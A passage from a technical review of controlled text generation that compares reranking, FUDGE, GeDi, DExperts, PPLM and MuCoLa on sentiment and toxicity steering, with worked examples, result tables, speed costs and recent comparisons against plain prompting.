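The formula for S suggests that generative classifiers have a different weakness. Suppose a fluent text has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the positive model and 10⁻²¹ under the negative one. The ratio is 10, so the classifier assigns a 91% probability to the positive label. A garbled text with probabilities of 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻⁶³ has a ratio of 1,000, which raises that figure to 99.9%, although both models give the text almost no probability. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested that a model of the inputs could lower a classifier's confidence in unnatural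 ones, but a classifier that uses only the ratio discards this information. Also requiring a minimum value of p(x | positive) would reject the garbled text. This requirement would work much like MuCoLa's fluency term, and without projection it would be just as unreliable on vectors that belong to no token.

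## Does scoring candidate words avoid the problem?

An attribute classifier can steer a language model without a gradient by scoring real words or finished texts, so that the method can favour those with the highest scores. The classifier then receives only vectors that real text produces, and no gain in score can be lost in conversion to words because the candidates are already words. But the classifier can still score real text incorrectly, and strong selection for high scores tends to pick out the texts it scores incorrectly.

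### Reranking finished texts

Reranking draws N texts from the unsteered language model and keeps the one with the highest score S:

x* = argmax S(xᵢ), over the samples x₁, …, x_N

Reranking can only choose a text that has been sampled, so reranking N samples makes any text at most N times as likely to be returned as it would be with a single sample. In the earlier soup example, the garbled string had a probability of 1 in 10 million. With ten samples, the probability that reranking returns it is at most 1 in a million, however high its score.

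The same limit applies to good texts. If a fraction r of the model's texts have the attribute, the chance that N samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)^N

With ten samples, this is 89% for r = 0.2, but only 10% for r = 0.01 and 1% for r = 0.001.

The classifier's mistakes also matter more for rare attributes. Suppose one text in 10,000 has the attribute, and the classifier gives a top score to all of these and to one in 1,000 of the others. About 91% of the top-scoring texts then lack the attribute, and drawing more samples doesn't change that share. If one text in five had the attribute, only 0.4% of the top-scoring texts would lack it. In Lin and Zhang's sampling test, the reward kept rising while accuracy began to fall, which may have had a similar cause.

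### Weighing each next word

Other methods apply the scorer at every word, so they don't depend on the model happening to produce a sample that scores well. In the formulas below, c is the text so far, w is a candidate for the next word, and p(w|c) is the unsteered model's probability of w. Each method computes a weight for every candidate, rescales the weights to sum to one, and picks the next word from the resulting distribution.

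Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, use Bayes' rule directly:

weight = p(w|c) · p(a|c, w)

FUDGE trains its classifier on the beginnings of texts, labelled by whether the finished text has the attribute. The classifier therefore estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute, whereas PPLM looks only one word ahead. For example, a FUDGE sample about space mentioned a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but it made "Earth", which was on the list, more likely to follow. To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 words to which the language model gives the highest probability.

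An ordinary classifier has to read each candidate separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a generative classifier, a language model trained on texts that begin with a label for their class. One pass with the wanted label and one with the unwanted label give probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the whole vocabulary. If the classes are equally common, the rule is

weight = p(w|c) · [ p⁺(c, w) / (p⁺(c, w) + p⁻(c, w)) ]^ω

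The exponent ω strengthens the steering. GeDi then removes many of the words with a low class probability.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune two models, an expert on texts with the attribute and an anti-expert on texts without it. They use the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the next word:

weight = p(w|c) · ( p⁺(w|c) / p⁻(w|c) )^α

Before applying this rule, DExperts discards unlikely words. It keeps only the unsteered model's most likely words, up to a total probability of 90%.

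The table uses invented probabilities to work through the choice of the next word after "The soup was". It assumes that the opening words favour neither class and leaves out GeDi's filter and its adjustment for text length. Liu, Sap and colleagues used the same exponents for sentiment, 30 for GeDi and 3.2 for DExperts.

| Candidate | Unsteered (%) | p⁺/p⁻ | Class probability | FUDGE (%) | GeDi (%) | DExperts without discarding (%) | DExperts (%) |
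|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| good | 39 | 3 | 0.75 | 69 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 99.9 |
| triumphant | 1 | 40 | 0.98 | 2 | 98.6 | 99.0 | discarded |

FUDGE chooses "good" most often, as Bayes' rule requires. Large exponents make "triumphant" almost certain to be chosen, although it is praise from film reviews and hardly fits soup. In DExperts, the exponent raises the advantage of "triumphant" over "good" from 13-fold to about 4,000-fold. Discarding unlikely words first prevents this. GeDi's filter instead removes words with low class probability, which here would include "good". All the candidates are real words, so using only real tokens doesn't protect the text from an overweighted score.

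A crude scorer can also fail the same way without using gradients. Yang and Klein tested a method that adds a fixed amount to the logit of every word on a topic list. It often did little more than repeat the listed words, much like PPLM's potato text. Human raters gave its fluency 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

### Results on GPT-2

Kumar and colleagues included all three methods when they tested MuCoLa on GPT-2 Large in 2022. Each method continued 15 prompts with 20 tokens of text meant to be positive. The methods in the table learned sentiment from film reviews, and the three classifiers described earlier evaluated the output.

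| Method | Film-review evaluator (% positive) | Yelp evaluator (% positive) | 15-dataset evaluator (% positive) | Perplexity | Passing a grammar check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 | 38.6 | 78.7 |
| FUDGE | 67.6 | 63.0 | 79.3 | 10.3 | 94.0 |
| GeDi | 99.0 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 268.7 | 54.0 |
| DExperts | 91.2 | 83.4 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 81.6 |
| MuCoLa | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 27.9 | 80.8 |

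GeDi's texts passed all three evaluators almost every time, but their perplexity was seven times that of unsteered text, and nearly half of them failed the grammar check. The evaluators may have overrated some of these texts, since classifiers are least reliable on garbled input. DExperts scored close to GeDi on two of the evaluators, with far less damage to fluency.

Human ratings in the GeDi paper suggest that its gains can be real. GPT-2 XL continued the openings of book chapters, and people rated the results for positivity from 1 to 5. Unsteered text scored 3.18. Steering towards positive text raised the score to 3.65 with GeDi and 3.53 with PPLM, while steering towards negative text lowered it to 1.98 with GeDi and 2.62 with PPLM. GeDi's text also resembled a book about as much as unsteered text did. Krause and colleagues always took the word with the highest weight and penalised repetition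 in this test, which may partly explain why steering harmed the text less here.

FUDGE's perplexity of 10.3 is far below that of unsteered text, which suggests predictable word choices or repetition rather than good writing. Suppose that at every position one word has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. Text drawn at random from these probabilities has a perplexity of about 14, whereas always choosing the most likely word gives a perplexity of 2. The share of distinct words in FUDGE's texts was 0.51, compared with 0.64 without steering.

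The cause may be the sampling settings rather than FUDGE's rule. In Yang and Klein's topic experiment, where every method sampled from the ten most likely words, FUDGE's perplexity was 40.7 and unsteered GPT-2's was 37.1. Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% for PPLM without reranking, and rated the two similarly for fluency.

### Writing what the model rarely writes

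Liu, Sap and colleagues tested how far each method could push GPT-2 Large against its tendencies. They sampled 25 continuations for each of many prompts, and called a prompt neutral if about half were positive and negative if none were. The table shows the percentage of texts that were positive when each method steered towards positive sentiment.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
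|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| Expert model alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |

Reranking those 25 samples would not have helped with the negative prompts, because none of the samples was positive. DExperts did better because it makes a small change at every word, and these changes add up. The expert alone did better still on negative prompts because it was not restricted to the unsteered model's likely words, but it tended to turn every text into a film review.

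The classifier that produced these percentages was trained on the same film reviews as the experts, so it may favour DExperts. But human raters also preferred DExperts. The opposite task, turning positive prompts negative, was easier for DExperts, and raters chose it for sentiment in 62% to 78% of comparisons with unsteered GPT-2, PPLM and two other methods.

PPLM hardly changed the sentiment after neutral prompts, but it increased perplexity almost fivefold, mostly because a few texts were extremely unpredictable. After negative prompts, 8.7% of its continuations were positive, compared with 0% without steering. That difference may be partly chance, because the 0% comes from the same samples used to select the prompts, and fresh samples would probably include some positive ones. These results are consistent with a false gain, but the paper doesn't report the scores from PPLM's own classifier.

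The test may also have been unfair to PPLM. PPLM was so slow that Liu, Sap and colleagues tuned it on only twenty prompts, for toxicity, and reused those settings for sentiment. Their step size of 0.20 was nearly seven times the 0.03 that Dathathri and colleagues used for sentiment on a smaller GPT-2. But PPLM barely reduced toxicity either, even though it was tuned for that task. At least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 51.8% of prompts with PPLM, compared with 52.0% without steering, 21.7% with GeDi and 12.8% with DExperts. Welbl and colleagues did reduce toxicity with PPLM on a different model, so its success seems to depend heavily on the model and settings.

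### Cost and access

On one graphics card, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write 20 tokens. DExperts took between 0.19 and 0.33 seconds, depending on the size of its experts, GeDi took 0.28 seconds, and PPLM took 25.4 seconds. In the time PPLM takes to write one text, reranking could draw about 270 ordinary ones, ignoring the short time needed to score them. If 1% of ordinary texts have the attribute, the chance of finding at least one is 93%. The chance falls to 24% if one in 1,000 has it, and to 3% if one in 10,000 does. PPLM's extra time could therefore be worthwhile only for rare attributes, and only if its gradient works for them.

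The difference in speed varies between tests. Krause and colleagues found PPLM 52 times slower than unsteered GPT-2 XL, and GeDi 1.6 times slower. Kumar and colleagues reported that MuCoLa was 15 to 20 times slower than methods that generate text from left to right.

GeDi and DExperts need trained language models instead of a small classifier, but training these can take little time or data. Fine-tuning the largest positive expert took just over three minutes, and training on about 650 toxic comments was enough for DExperts to roughly match GeDi on toxicity.

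PPLM needs the language model's hidden states and gradients, whereas these three methods need only its next-word probabilities and a scorer that uses the same tokens. Liu, Sap and colleagues could therefore steer GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most likely words at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. Reranking needs only finished texts, so it works with any model.

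### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran published systems on the same prompts. They averaged the results of three sentiment classifiers, and positive and negative sentiment were targets equally often. BOLT, like PPLM, uses gradients while generating text.

| Method | Correct sentiment (%) | Seconds per text |
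|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 73.8 | 37.4 |
| BOLT | 63.6 | 22.8 |
| GeDi | 91.2 | 2.8 |
| DExperts | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 90.7 | 1.9 |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 79.8 | 1.4 |

GeDi and a plain request to Llama 2 both did much better than the two gradient methods, in far less time. PPLM may have had some help, because its input began with the name of the wanted attribute. The DExperts result probably comes from a fault in the setup. On neutral prompts DExperts scored 50.5%, compared with 95.4% in the original paper, and Kumar and colleagues also found it highly effective. A system that steered every text towards the same sentiment would score 50% on this test. No human raters took part, and the models are several years old.

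Tests on newer models rarely include word-by-word scoring. The closest is Lin and Zhang's experiment, in which reranking clearly beat changing the logits along a gradient and did nearly as well as using the gradient only to suggest real tokens.

More of the recent tests include plain prompting. A prompt consists of real tokens and needs no attribute classifier, so there is no score to exploit unless someone searches for prompts that raise one. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also found no steering method, including ODESteer, with a better balance than prompting when they counted effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

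Prompting may also show how to improve steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that a prompt changes the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to imitate it, and these compared well with prompting on *AxBench* and on steering towards personas. When Yang and colleagues tested a version that acts on every layer of Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, but it still had greater side effects than a prompt.
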